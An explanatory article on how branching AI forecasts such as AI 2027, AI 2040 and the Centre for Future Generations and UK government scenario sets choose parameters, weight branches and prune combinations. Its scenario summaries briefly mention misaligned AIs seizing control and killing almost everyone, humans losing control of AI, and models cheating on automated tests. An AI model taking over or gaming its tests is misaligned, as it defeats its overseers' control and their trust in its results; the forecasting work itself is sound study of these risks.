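# Conditional and branching AI scenario forecasts: varying named parameters and publishing several futures

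## What a branching AI forecast is and what it claims

A branching AI forecast is a set of written accounts of how artificial intelligence might develop, which begin with the same events and then diverge. It follows events to a point where things could go more than one way, such as a government signing a treaty or refusing to, or a new training method working or failing, and describes what comes after each possibility. Many other AI forecasts give a single date or number, such as the year when machines will be able to do most paid work. Research groups have published several branching forecasts since 2025, and the UK government has published something closely related.

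In an invented example, a forecaster expects an AI company to automate nearly all of its own programming in 2028. The national government must then decide whether companies need a licence for larger training runs, the long computations that produce new AI models. With licences, the next generation of models arrives in 2031, and the forecaster puts the chance of a serious accident by 2032 at 10 percent. Without them, it arrives in 2029, and the chance is 30 percent.

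Each complete account of events, from the beginning to one of the two outcomes, is a *scenario*. The events up to 2028, which both scenarios share, form the *trunk*. The government's decision is the *branch point*, and the licensing rule is the *parameter*, a named quantity or condition whose value differs between branches. The division is a *decision branch* because somebody chooses the rule. If it depended instead on whether a new training method works, which nobody chooses, it would be a *chance branch*. The figures of 10 and 30 percent are *conditional probabilities*, the chances of an accident if a particular branch happens. If the forecaster also gives the government a 30 percent chance of requiring licences, the *branch weights* are 0.3 and 0.7, and the overall chance of an accident is 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.7 × 0.30 = 0.24. This calculation works because the government must either require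 licences or not. Weights add up to one only when the branches exclude each other and cover every case.

The date on the trunk also needs careful reading. Suppose the forecaster's probabilities for the year of automation are 10 percent for 2027, 30 for 2028, 20 for 2029, 15 for 2030 and 25 for some later year. The *mode*, or single likeliest year, is 2028. The *median*, the year when the cumulative probability reaches 50 percent, is 2029. Such distributions tend to have a long tail of late dates, because a technology can't arrive before today but can arrive decades late, and this tail makes the median later than the mode. A forecaster who sets a scenario in 2028 has picked the likeliest year but still thinks there is a 60 percent chance that automation will come later.

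*AI 2027*, the best-known work of this kind, was released in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small American nonprofit. It describes AI systems overtaking humans at every cognitive task during 2027. In November 2025 the authors added a note to prevent misunderstandings, explaining that 2027 had been their modal (single most likely) year and that their medians were somewhat later. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), a consultant's guide to the group's next scenario, reports the figures from the group's website. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who leads the project, had a median of 2028 for artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most valuable work as well as people can). His co-authors' medians ran from 2031 to 2035, so most of the authors gave at least even odds to AGI arriving after 2030.

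### Forecast, exploration and recommendation

A set of AI scenarios may be a forecast of what will probably happen, an exploration of what could happen, or a recommendation about what somebody should do, with a prediction of the effects. Readers cannot tell which from the stories alone, because all three are written in much the same way, with dates, fictional companies and worried officials. The difference matters because a fair objection to a forecast may not apply to an exploration or a recommendation.

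*AI 2027* is a forecast, and its authors say they are aiming for predictive accuracy and not recommending anything. In the part of the story both endings share, a fictional company called OpenBrain uses AI to speed up its own research, China steals its model, and staff find signs that the newest systems are misaligned, meaning they pursue goals their makers did not intend. A committee of company and government figures then votes on whether to slow down. If it votes to race on, the AIs gain control of the economy and kill almost everyone in 2030. If it votes to slow down, the company moves to a safer design and the American systems turn out to be aligned. The authors seem to consider the race ending more likely. When the host of AXRP, a podcast on AI safety research, put this to co-author Eli Lifland in the episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), he did not dispute it.

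The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) explores five possible futures, from "Slow Burn", in which progress slows, to "Take-Off", in which AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The office states that these are not predictions and does not assess their likelihood. It deliberately assumes that the UK government does not intervene, so that officials can test a policy by adding it to each scenario. This is unrealistic, since a government that had read the scenarios would presumably act. The office also expects the real future to mix the scenarios or move from one to another, so it would make no sense to divide probability among them. The set is only loosely a branching forecast, because its scenarios differ in how far AI has advanced by 2030 and in the surrounding conditions. In a strict branching forecast, the scenarios share a story that splits at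 a stated event.

*The future of AI*, from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, splits each of its five scenarios into two endings. The centre chose the scenarios for diversity as well as plausibility, and wants policymakers to test their plans against all of them. In the scenario called "Plateau", progress has stalled by the start of 2027, and the leading company is relying on one last training run with five times the computing power of any public model. In one ending the run disappoints, AI investment collapses, and people are left with cheap, modestly useful tools. In the other it succeeds, a rival releases a comparable model for anyone to download, outsiders remove the safeguards, and a wave of automated hacking follows. This is a chance branch, because nobody decides whether the run will work, and policymakers can only prepare for either result. The committee vote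 in *AI 2027* is a decision branch, which policymakers could try to influence by lobbying.

After *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project turned to recommending policy in *AI 2040*, published on 9 July 2026. In this scenario, superintelligence (AI far better than the best humans at every cognitive task) would arrive in 2030 by default, but a deal between the United States and China delays it until 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes the group recommending a deal among "all major world powers" and a "verified slowdown" by the two leading ones. The scenario branches in 2029, when the American government can pursue that slowdown (Plan A), sabotage China's programme (Plan B), let the leading company spend some of its lead on safety (Plan C), race (Plan D) or halt frontier development (Plan S).

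A recommendation of this sort still contains a forecast. Hamamoto reports that the authors recommend carrying out Plan A and predict the effects that would follow. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of the text, explains that the authors have America make only good choices, but every other country has to behave believably, which includes trying to cheat. So the authors are predicting what would happen if the United States acted in a certain way, and they do not expect it to. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Kokotajlo, they give Plan A or something like it a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening. Hamamoto, working from one of the plan's supplements, gives 3 to 15 percent. Either figure would make Plan A a poor best guess about the future, but a low probability is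 no objection to a recommendation, as long as somebody could carry it out. Critics would do better to question the predicted effects, including whether China would agree, whether inspectors could find the hidden chips, and whether a decade would be enough.

### From one path to several

*AI 2027* grew out of an earlier forecast with no branches, "What 2026 Looks Like", a year-by-year account that Kokotajlo published in August 2021. He had meant to continue it to AGI and beyond but, as he put it in the post announcing *AI 2027*, he "chickened out" and stopped at 2026. The AI Futures Project credits the piece with predicting models that reason step by step in text, greater use of computing power when models answer, sweeping US controls on chip exports, and training runs costing $100 million. It acknowledges that the piece got many other things wrong. The forecasters are assessing their own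 work here, but the 2021 text is public, so anyone can check their assessment.

*AI 2027* grew out of a draft that Lifland wrote in early 2024. Its team finished the race ending first, then added a more hopeful branch from roughly the same premises. Civil servants had meanwhile been working in a different tradition, scenario planning, which sets out to produce several futures from the start. The Government Office for Science made its first set of AI scenarios in 2023 with the help of more than 70 experts, and published it in April 2025, the same month as *AI 2027*. That summer, *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), which sets out the Centre for Future Generations' scenarios, combined the two traditions. It used the planners' methods to choose its futures and presented them as dated narratives with forks. The Centre had also sought informal feedback from existing scenario projects,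 including *AI 2027*.

The UK office replaced its set of scenarios in June 2026 because AI capabilities, investment and geopolitics had all shifted so much since 2023. *AI 2040* followed in July, with five plans and a later default date. According to Hamamoto, its authors moved the date partly to spread their scenarios across their uncertainty, so the two big scenarios, published fifteen months apart, work to some extent as a pair of branches on timing.

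### Why authors publish more than one future

Adding detail to a scenario makes it more vivid but less probable. If a story contains ten independent claims, each 80 percent likely, the chance that all ten come true is 0.8 to the tenth power, about 11 percent. In a real scenario, one claim coming true often makes others more likely, which raises the figure, but a long scenario contains hundreds of claims. Lifland told AXRP that *AI 2027* was meant to be as plausible as possible given its level of detail. The team tried to get the large matters right, such as timing, misalignment and government involvement, and accepted that many details were unlikely. He recalled a probability of perhaps 10 or 20 percent for the specific goals that the scenario gives its AI systems, and any other specific guess would have been unlikely too.

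A scenario that follows the most likely event at every step will contain too few shocks. Lifland gives the example of an extraordinary event with a 3 percent chance of happening each month. The best guess for any given month is that it will not happen, but the chance that it happens at least once in two years is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or about 52 percent. A scenario with the right number of shocks must therefore include some that the author does not individually expect. Lifland thought in hindsight that *AI 2027* probably had too few. A second branch does not solve this problem, but it stops readers from taking one path as everything the authors believe. Lifland gave this as one reason for the scenario's two endings, because a single ending might have made the authors seem more confident than they were.

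He also wanted to see what success would require. For a while the authors tried to write an ending in which the world slows down for long enough to survive even if alignment takes much more than two or three months. They could not make the geopolitics believable, and the slowdown ending they published depends on a good deal of luck. Their later work turns this exercise into a method. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes "scenario scrutiny" as testing a policy proposal by writing out in full how it might work in practice. Failing to write a believable scenario is weak evidence that the outcome is implausible, since the failure may be due as much to the writers' limitations as to real obstacles. The same group later wrote a long slowdown in *AI 2040*, but only by assuming that the American government has unusual foresight.

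The most practical argument for conditional forecasts is that they help people make decisions. In the licensing example, the overall chance of an accident was 24 percent. That figure correctly summarises the forecaster's beliefs, but it is nearly useless to the government because neither of its options leads to 24 percent. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) make the same complaint about forecasts in general. They write that an official learns little from a 20 percent chance of some event about whether a given course of action would change it, and that this is partly why officials have underused forecasts. They want forecasters to build their work around conditional questions about how timelines or capabilities would change under different investment, strategic or diplomatic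 choices. They also recommend using forecasts to structure scenarios. Defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. The researchers disclose that large language models did the primary drafting of the report, while humans supplied direction, peer review, fact-checking and revision. This matters little for the report's case for conditional questions, because readers can check that argument themselves.

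The probability of an accident *given* licensing can mislead a government that wants to know the *effect* of licensing. Suppose that governments require licences only after a near-disaster. Licences would then be most common in worlds where the technology had already proved dangerous, so accidents might be more frequent with licences than without, even if every licence reduced the risk. A shared trunk partly solves this problem. If both branches start from the same company, models and rivalries, the author has to trace the difference in outcome to the choice itself. Scenarios that differ in everything at once don't allow this comparison.

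### What the extra branches cost

Detailed scenarios take a lot of work to write, and each new branch adds more dated events to keep consistent. The AI Futures Project spent most of a year on *AI 2040*. Even small changes require a lot of rewriting. Lifland said the authors' timeline and takeoff forecasts led to few changes in the story of *AI 2027* because moving its events to 2028 or 2029, or making the takeoff twice as fast or slow, would have meant rewriting too much of it.

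Authors usually save effort by writing some branches in less detail. *AI 2040* follows Plan A through the 2030s over most of its 90 pages and leaves the other four plans to an appendix, where the Plan C branch eventually refers readers to the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*. This is reasonable for people who want to recommend Plan A, but it makes the comparison uneven, because a plan's difficulties tend to show up only when somebody writes it out, and four of the five plans are written in much less detail.

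Branches also make a forecast harder to check. *AI 2027* says it makes concrete predictions so that people can judge years later who was right. This works well enough for the trunk, but after the fork it works for one branch at most. If the government in the example requires licences, nobody will ever observe what would have happened without them, so the figure of 30 percent can never be checked. The UK scenarios cannot be tested this way either, because they come without likelihoods and the real future may combine elements of all five. Sarma and colleagues point out that AI forecasting already lacks the resolved forecasts needed to measure calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. A branching forecast adds many claims, of which events will settle relatively few.

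## Choosing the parameters and defining them

Each extra branch takes so much work that authors can vary only a few parameters, and their choice limits which decisions the scenarios can inform. Scenarios in which no outcome depends on the supply of chips, for instance, are little help to an official deciding on chip policy. The Centre for Future Generations has published an unusually full record of how it chose its parameters, including most of the ones it rejected and why.

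### From 25 candidates to nine

The centre's staff began with 25 candidate parameters. They included a parameter if a change in its value could alter a major decision, for example by redirecting billions in AI investment, reshaping an international agreement or changing the priorities of safety research. They then kept nine, chosen to influence one another as little as possible, a criterion they call causal independence. The published tables list 22 of the 25: the nine they kept, ten "upstream" parameters and three "downstream" ones.

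An upstream parameter matters mainly because it changes another parameter. One candidate was whether AI developers, who may run out of good text to train on, would find a way to increase the supply at least fivefold. If they failed, AI would probably not reach the point of automating AI research, so the centre kept automated research and dropped the supply of text. A downstream parameter is mostly a consequence of the others. The centre dropped job loss, defined as AI raising American unemployment by at least five percentage points, because it depends largely on how autonomous AI systems become.

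Some invented numbers show what goes wrong if an author keeps both a cause and its effect. Suppose developers have an even chance of solving the data problem, and AI automates research with a probability of 60 percent if they do and 2 percent if they don't. Two yes-or-no parameters make four combinations:

- data solved, research automated: 30 percent
- data solved, research not automated: 20 percent
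- data not solved, research not automated: 49 percent
- data not solved, research automated: 1 percent

The last combination is close to impossible. The second and third would look much the same to a government, because the data problem matters mainly through its effect on research. So the four combinations yield only two futures worth writing about. Each further yes-or-no parameter doubles the number of combinations.

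A drawback of the independence filter is that it excludes upstream factors, which are often the ones governments can influence most directly. The centre rejected AI companies' security against theft as upstream, partly because it affects how quickly China can catch up. A government can impose security standards, but it can't simply choose the size of its lead over China. Rejected factors can still appear in the stories as causes. The shortage of data is a premise of the "Plateau" scenario, and a Chinese invasion of Taiwan disrupts chip supplies in the "Hot War" ending.

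The filter also works badly for feedback loops. The centre considered a public backlash in which more than 70 percent of Americans, Europeans and Chinese want to shut down AI progress completely. It classed this as upstream because the backlash could stop companies from building larger models or lead to a treaty. But rapid AI progress would presumably cause the backlash, so it is also downstream. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that AI risk scenarios neglect such reactions. He is criticising two accounts of gradual human disempowerment, not the centre's work, and objects that in both, feedback only ever makes the danger worse and society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He thinks the real future probably has more branching points than such accounts allow. If he is right, an author who expects a backlash to reverse AI progress should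 consider giving it a branch, even though it fails the independence test.

The nine remaining parameters are not fully independent either. The centre later discarded every combination in which rivalry between the United States and China escalates without automated AI research, because it thought governments would not treat AI as a security priority in that case.

Neither of the centre's two filters is based on how uncertain a parameter is. The Government Office for Science, by contrast, required the six "critical uncertainties" behind its scenarios for 2030 to be both influential and highly uncertain. Requiring uncertainty seems sensible, since a parameter whose value is nearly certain produces one branch that almost nobody needs. The centre's original list included the result of the American presidential election of November 2024, which belonged in the trunk once the vote had taken place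 partway through the project.

### The nine definitions

The centre turned each of its nine parameters into a yes-or-no condition. In the table, operations are the individual calculations a computer performs during training, and open weights are model files that anyone can download and run.

| Parameter | Condition for "yes" |
|---|---|
| Economically useful agents | AI reliably performs well-defined tasks of more than five steps that are common in low-to-average-paid jobs, and roughly matches humans on all relevant agent benchmarks, such as GAIA and WebArena |
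| Automated AI research | AI can speed up the whole research and development process at least threefold, whether or not anyone uses it to do so |
| Guardrails against misuse | Safeguards on closed models and biological design tools are good enough to prevent misuse causing over 1 million deaths, over 100 billion in economic damage or changes of over 3% in election outcomes |
| Scalable alignment | A known method robustly makes AI share its developer's goals, even where humans can no longer give accurate feedback |
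| Narrow US lead over China | The leading American developer is less than one year ahead of the leading Chinese one |
| Clear front-runner | One developer is at least one year ahead of its competitors |
| Powerful open-weight models | The weights of at least one model trained with more than 10²⁷ operations are public |
| Escalating US–China rivalry | Both governments have launched big projects (such as investments of over $10 billion) to win a decisive advantage through AI |
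| Multilateral safety agreement | At least 20 countries or regions, including the US, the EU and China, adopt binding limits on developing AI above some threshold |

An author can test such a definition by imagining two strangers who each use it and all the public evidence to judge whether the condition holds. If they would often disagree, the author can't say which branch the world has taken.

The multilateral agreement does well on this test because the strangers can read the treaty and count the parties. Open-weight models do fairly well. Anyone can see whether a model's weights are public, but the strangers may have to estimate how many operations were used to train it. They must also decide whether to count earlier training when a company builds a new model from an old one. They would probably agree about any model far above or below the threshold.

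Automated AI research is much harder to define. A threefold speed-up is relative to how fast research would have gone without AI, which nobody can observe. For its charts, the centre uses RE-Bench, seven machine-learning research tasks from the evaluation group METR. The starting solution scores 0 and a strong reference solution scores 1. Two people could agree on a score, but they would have no obvious way to convert it into a speed-up of the whole research process.

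Scalable alignment fails the test because it requires a method to work when humans can no longer reliably judge whether it is working. The guardrails condition is similarly hard to judge, because ten years without a catastrophe could mean that the safeguards worked or that nobody seriously tried to cause one. Its definition also covers only closed models and biological design tools, so it leaves out misuse of an open-weight chatbot.

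The narrow American lead fails for a simpler reason: the centre defines it in two contradictory ways. In its table, the lead must be less than a year, but in a later passage on the combinations it discarded, the United States must be at least a year ahead. The centre rules out worlds that have both a clear front-runner and this lead but no multilateral agreement. Under the first definition, this makes sense if the front-runner is American, since a company a year ahead of everyone must be a year ahead of China. Under the second, it rules out the ordinary possibility that one American company is well ahead of everybody else. The table's definition also covers cases where the United States is behind. If a Chinese company were two years ahead, the leading American developer would still be, read literally, "less than one year ahead", and the answer would be yes.

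### Turning a vague worry into a question

McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) faced the same difficulty in *Conditional Trees* when they turned experts' concerns about AI into forecasting questions. One expert worried about an incident in which AI locks many people out of control over their own lives in some important administrative matter. The question writers replaced this with a list of events, any one of which would count if it happened by 2030. For example, AI systems could cut off at least 1 percent of a country's population from a non-trivial part of their money for a year, or prevent at least 5 percent of voting-age citizens in a liberal democracy from taking part in a national election. The writers noted that American laws against voting by felons already exclude about 2.5 percent of the voting-age population, so the election threshold is about twice that share.

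The writers considered several versions of each question and looked for two kinds of error. A false positive means the question resolves yes although the expert's worry has not come true, and a false negative is the reverse. They also moved thresholds that made either answer too likely. When no statistic was suitable, they sometimes relied on a panel. One question asks whether terrorists or other small groups could create a pathogen capable of causing human extinction. It requires at least 60 percent of a panel of virologists and synthetic biologists to agree that such a pathogen is or will be possible. A panel could also fix the centre's definition of scalable alignment. The strangers would then check what experts believe, which is easier than checking whether the method works, but somebody would have to assemble the panel and the experts could be wrong.

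### What a threshold leaves out

Yes-or-no parameters are easy to combine, but they hide large differences within a category and exaggerate small ones near the cutoff. Under the centre's definition, American leads of one month and 11 months are both narrow, but a lead of 13 months is not. A threefold speed-up of research falls in the same category as a hundredfold one. The conditions also have no deadlines, so automating research in 2027 and in 2035 both count as yes, although a government would have eight more years to prepare for the second.

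Adding a date to each condition easily solves the last problem. Using three levels instead of two solves part of the first, but it raises the number of possible combinations of nine parameters from 512 to 19,683. The British scenarios use axes instead of thresholds. According to Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy*, the Government Office for Science gives each uncertainty an axis between two extremes. This allows for intermediate cases, but officials can't use an axis to determine when the world has moved from one scenario to another. Özcan and colleagues place their finished scenarios on axes for speed of progress and concentration of AI development, and admit that neither dimension is precisely defined. This seems reasonable as long as the scenarios also have thresholds that can be checked. An author who is unsure where to put a threshold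 can move it and see whether the story changes, much as a modeller varies the inputs to a numerical model.

A fixed threshold can also become outdated before the forecast ends. The centre put the largest training run of 2024 at about 4.6 × 10²⁶ operations. At the lowest starting growth rate in its scenarios, a factor of 2.5 per year, the largest run would reach about 1.15 × 10²⁷ a year later, already past the threshold for a "powerful" open-weight model. Even in "Plateau", where progress stalls, the largest public models are well over 10²⁷ by the middle of 2026. The threshold therefore separates exceptional models from ordinary ones for only a year or two of a forecast that runs into the 2030s. Better training methods make it even less useful, because models can do more with the same number of operations. In the ending of "Plateau" in which automated hacking spreads, governments ban the release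 of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That ban would cover a model trained with 5 × 10²⁶ operations, which the centre's definition would not count as powerful.

Benchmarks become outdated when AI systems get nearly everything right. The centre expected RE-Bench scores to level off at around 1.7, and in its fastest scenario, "Take-off", they do so before the story divides. From 2029 onwards the scores are identical in both endings, so they can't distinguish the ending in which humans lose control of AI from the other. An author can reduce the problem by using a relative threshold, such as an open-weight model coming within six months of the best closed one, or by naming in advance a replacement test for when the first stops being informative.

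### Ranking candidates by information

Authors who still have too many parameters can ask how far the answer to each would move their estimate of the outcome they care about. Let *p* be the current probability of the outcome and *q* the probability that the answer is yes. The outcome's probability becomes *p*₁ after a yes and *p*₀ after a no. For a consistent forecaster,

*p* = *q* × *p*₁ + (1 − *q*) × *p*₀.

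Expected increases and decreases therefore cancel out, and the useful figure is the average size of the change, ignoring its direction:

expected change = *q* × |*p*₁ − *p*| + (1 − *q*) × |*p*₀ − *p*|.

In the earlier licensing example, the outcome is a serious accident and a yes means that the government requires licences, so *p* = 0.24, *q* = 0.3, *p*₁ = 0.10 and *p*₀ = 0.30. The expected change is 0.3 × 0.14 + 0.7 × 0.06 = 0.084, or 8.4 percentage points. A more dramatic question is whether a whistle-blower will reveal that a leading company has switched off its safety systems. A forecaster might think this has a 1 percent chance of happening and would raise the probability of an accident to 90 percent. If it doesn't happen, the probability falls only slightly, to about 23.3 percent. The expected change is about 1.3 points, far less than for the licensing question, because the revelation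 is so unlikely.

The formula also gives a numerical version of the centre's independence filter. In the data problem example, if the chance of an accident is 40 percent when AI automates research and 5 percent when it doesn't, whether or not developers solve the data problem, then learning whether AI has automated research moves the estimate by about 15 points on average. Learning whether developers have solved the data problem moves it by about 10, so both questions would rank high on a list. But a forecaster who already knows whether AI has automated research learns nothing more about the chance of an accident from the answer about data. Authors should therefore pick the most informative parameter first, then rank the remaining ones again within each of its branches.

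McCaslin and colleagues use a different measure of change, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which statisticians use to compare probability distributions. For a yes-or-no outcome, the divergence of a new probability *a* from an old one *b* is

D(*a*, *b*) = *a* ln(*a*/*b*) + (1 − *a*) ln((1 − *a*)/(1 − *b*)).

The *value of information* of a question is *q* × D(*p*₁, *p*) + (1 − *q*) × D(*p*₀, *p*). The researchers divide this by −*p* ln *p* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*), the value of learning the outcome itself, which is the largest value possible. The result is the share of the forecaster's uncertainty that the answer is expected to remove, about 4.7 percent for the licensing question and 1.8 percent for the whistle-blower question. The two questions rank in the same order as before, but the gap is smaller because this measure gives more weight to large changes of mind.

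### The conditional trees study

McCaslin and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute developed their method between May 2022 and October 2023 to find the events that would be most informative about whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They defined extinction as a fall in the world's population below 5,000. AI has changed so much since 2023 that their probabilities are mainly of historical interest, but the method is still useful.

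The researchers interviewed 21 experts and three "superforecasters", generalists with excellent records on shorter-term questions, for about an hour each. The interviewees usually named events that had at least a 10 percent chance of happening, first by 2030 and then by later dates, and that would greatly increase their estimate of the risk. These events formed a *conditional tree*, a diagram in which each event makes the next one more or less likely. The researchers produced 75 questions from the interviews. Eight superforecasters who were sceptical about the danger spent about a minute forecasting each one, and the researchers used these forecasts, among other criteria, to shorten the list. The superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each remaining question, while 11 experts, most of them much more worried, each answered a random selection. The superforecasters also rated ten popular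 AI questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold.

Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative to the superforecasters as the popular ones, which was a statistically significant difference. For later dates they were eleven times as informative, but the difference was not significant. The best question was whether AI would cause more than a million unintended deaths, followed by an ineffective global response. It reduced the superforecasters' uncertainty by 6.3 percent on average, compared with 0.27 percent for a popular question about a long-running bet on the Turing test. The comparison is a little unfair to the forecasting sites, because their users choose questions they find interesting or important in themselves.

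US–China rivalry is one of the centre's nine parameters and drives much of the plot of *AI 2027*, but a question about an AI arms race reduced the superforecasters' uncertainty about extinction by only 0.26 percent and the experts' by 0.37 percent. The question was clumsy, since very high private investment with no dominant company would have counted as a yes even without a contest between governments. Extinction is also only one of the outcomes that rivalry might affect. Still, the result is a reason to check whether a familiar theme changes the outcome before building branches around it.

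The two groups often disagreed about which questions mattered. The experts' top question was whether the world would still lack an aligned AGI in 2070. Answering it would remove 14.7 percent of their uncertainty but only 0.37 percent of the superforecasters'. Such a ranking reflects the beliefs of the people who supplied the numbers, so an author writing for sceptical officials may need different parameters from one writing for worried researchers.

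With so few participants, one person could also decide a ranking. The question about AI locking people out of their money, votes or movements came second among the superforecasters, with an average of 3.55 percent, but about 3.1 points of that came from a single respondent, who gave the event a 0.5 percent chance and said it would raise the risk of extinction from 0.1 percent to 10 percent. This unlikely event therefore accounted for about half of the respondent's total estimate of the risk. Three of the other seven would not have changed their estimates.

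The first round of selection also worked poorly. Colleagues who knew the experts' views well ranked the questions on their behalf, but these rankings were weakly related to what the experts found informative. A question about AI buying goods on its own, which the researchers had drawn at random from the low-ranked ones as a check, came second among the experts' questions for 2030. The centre may have discarded good candidates in the same way, because it chose its nine parameters through internal discussion before showing outside experts its draft scenarios.

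Participants also found conditional probabilities difficult. Many first gave answers implying that extinction was less likely overall than extinction together with the event, which is impossible. Authors can catch this mistake by checking that *q* × *p*₁ is never larger than *p*.

A question can score highly and still be a poor branch point. The superforecasters' third-ranked question was whether revenue from deep learning would double every two years until 2030. The researchers did not require the events to be causes, and rapid revenue growth may be a sign of fast progress without causing much of it, so the question is a better indicator than a parameter. The score also does not measure whether the answer would change anyone's decision, so the centre's test of relevance to decisions is still necessary. If a government would require licences whether the risk was 10 percent or 30 percent,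 a question that moved its estimate between those figures would not help it decide whether to require them.

Some later projects have used the method. In August 2024, Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* opened ten of the questions to the site's users, in a series that runs until 2100. FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios* describes a commercial tool that forecasts an outcome twice, once with a given condition and once without it. These two forecasts are *p*₁ and *p*₀, and a user who adds a value for *q* can calculate the rest. FutureSearch claims that producing both forecasts together keeps them consistent.

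*CruxBench* (2026) uses value of information to test AI models. Each model receives a long-range question and writes several shorter-term ones that should help answer it. The data come from a forecasting platform and include forecasts for the long-range question from just before each short-term question resolved and from afterwards. They cannot include the forecast people would have made if the short-term question had resolved the other way. If it resolved yes and *q* is known, the equation above gives the missing value as *p*₀ = (*p* − *q* × *p*₁)/(1 − *q*), but only if the forecasters were consistent and no other news changed their minds at the same time.

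## Reducing many combinations to a few futures

Nine yes-or-no parameters can combine in 2⁹ = 512 ways, too many to write up or read. The Centre for Future Generations reduced them with *morphological analysis*, which involves listing every combination of parameter values, removing those that don't make sense, and grouping similar ones so that one scenario can describe each group. The centre chose this method because it can handle more than two dimensions and had worked in Norwegian security planning.

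Authors can check pairs of parameters instead of inspecting all 512 combinations one at a time. Nine parameters form 36 pairs, and each pair has four possible settings (yes–yes, yes–no, no–yes and no–no), which makes 144 settings to check. Striking out one of them removes 128 combinations, a quarter of the total, because the other seven parameters can take any values. Striking out a setting of three parameters removes 64. Checking pairs shortens the work more when parameters have more values. With three levels each, there are 19,683 combinations but only 324 pair settings.

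### Four rules that leave 210 combinations

The centre lists four exclusions:

| Excluded setting | The centre's reason |
|---|---|
| Alignment unsolved, AI research not automated | Alignment matters less when AI is less capable |
| Clear front-runner, narrow US lead over China, no multilateral agreement | The first two can't both hold without an agreement |
| Powerful open-weight models, inadequate guardrails | Policymakers need to see cases of misuse |
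| Escalating US–China rivalry, AI research not automated | Governments would not treat AI as a security priority |

Some combinations break two rules at once, so simply adding up the removals would count them twice. It is easier to divide the parameters into four blocks that no rule crosses:

- Useful agents appear in none of the rules, so both values remain.
- Automated research, alignment and rivalry have eight settings. All four with automated research survive. Without it, only one does, in which alignment is solved and rivalry does not escalate. That leaves five.
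- The front-runner, the American lead and the agreement have eight settings, of which the rules remove one, leaving seven.
- Open weights and guardrails have four settings, of which the rules remove one, leaving three.

The number of surviving combinations is 2 × 5 × 7 × 3 = 210.

The rule on open weights seems to be reversed. The centre's explanation says it left out powerful open-weight models without large-scale misuse, which would mean excluding open weights with adequate guardrails. The printed setting would instead remove the worlds with misuse, including the ending of "Plateau" in which hackers strip the safeguards from a public model. This is presumably a mistake, and the total is 210 either way.

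The rule on alignment has a similar problem. Taken literally, it removes every world without automated research unless somebody has solved alignment. That would probably rule out "Plateau", because its developers can't even stop their models from cheating on automated tests. If alignment matters less in worlds without automated research, it makes sense to ignore the parameter there and merge its two settings into one. Merging also leaves five settings in the block, so the total does not change, but it keeps "Plateau" possible.

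Only two of the four rules, those on rivalry and the front-runner, are about plausibility. Applying them alone leaves 2 × 6 × 7 × 4 = 336 combinations. The other two rules remove a further 126 that the centre considered less relevant, and it says explicitly that unlikelihood was not its reason for leaving out harmless open-weight models. Readers can't tell from the finished scenarios alone whether a future was left out as implausible or as unhelpful, so authors should publish the reason for each exclusion, as the centre did.

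The total also depends on which pairs the authors think to question. None of the four rules excludes AI that triples the speed of AI research but can't reliably do five-step office tasks. Excluding that combination too would have reduced the total from 210 to 126. But the centre may have been right to allow it, since developers could train a system so heavily on programming that it was poor at ordinary office work.

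### From 210 combinations to ten endings

The four rules reduce the number of combinations by a factor of about 2.4, to 210. The centre then used judgement to reduce these to about ten narratives, a further factor of 21. Its staff looked for important states of the world, such as a US–China contest that might turn into a conflict. They described a typical version, with automated research, a narrow American lead and no treaty, then asked whether changing the other parameters would matter to policymakers. If it wouldn't, they did not give the variation its own story.

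If rivalry is escalating, 12 of the 210 combinations fit this description. Somebody has solved alignment in only half of them, which some readers would consider the most important difference of all. The centre does not list which combinations went into which narrative, so this step is harder to check than the four rules.

The ten narratives changed during drafting. The centre had assumed that an arms race would lead to acute conflict, but outside experts thought a long standoff was also possible, so "Arms Race" has one ending for each outcome. Where narratives had similar early years, the centre gave them the same opening and let them diverge at a distinctive event. This eventually produced five scenarios with two endings each.

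The forks came from editorial choices as much as from the parameters. "Big AI", for example, ends either with AI agents doing an estimated 40 percent of American cognitive work, or with three American companies threatening to withdraw their services from governments that try to regulate them. None of the nine parameters clearly separates these endings. Both may be useful to a regulator, but the second depends on how much power companies have over governments, which was not even among the published candidate parameters. When an ending depends on something outside the list, authors should consider adding it as a parameter and rechecking the combinations.

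### How the UK government chose five

For its first set of scenarios in 2023, the Government Office for Science chose five critical uncertainties and defined two extremes for each, giving 32 combinations. Testing whether each outcome was consistent with every other reduced these to 13, and experts then voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative. The tests cut the number by a factor of about 2.5, almost the same as the centre's rules, but the office had started with far fewer combinations, so the remaining list was short enough for the experts to read.

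For its 2026 scenarios, the office separated labour displacement from adoption, because how many people use AI is a different question from how it affects jobs. This brought the number of uncertainties to six, each scored from 1 to 5. A 5 for distribution means that many companies and countries compete at the frontier, a 5 for security means that AI mostly does what people intend, and a 5 for displacement means that AI mainly replaces workers.

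| Scenario | Capability | Distribution | Security | Adoption | Displacement | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The office's assumption that the UK government does not intervene also keeps the set small. If the office had included three possible policies, each adopted or not, it would have needed eight versions of every scenario, or 40 in all.

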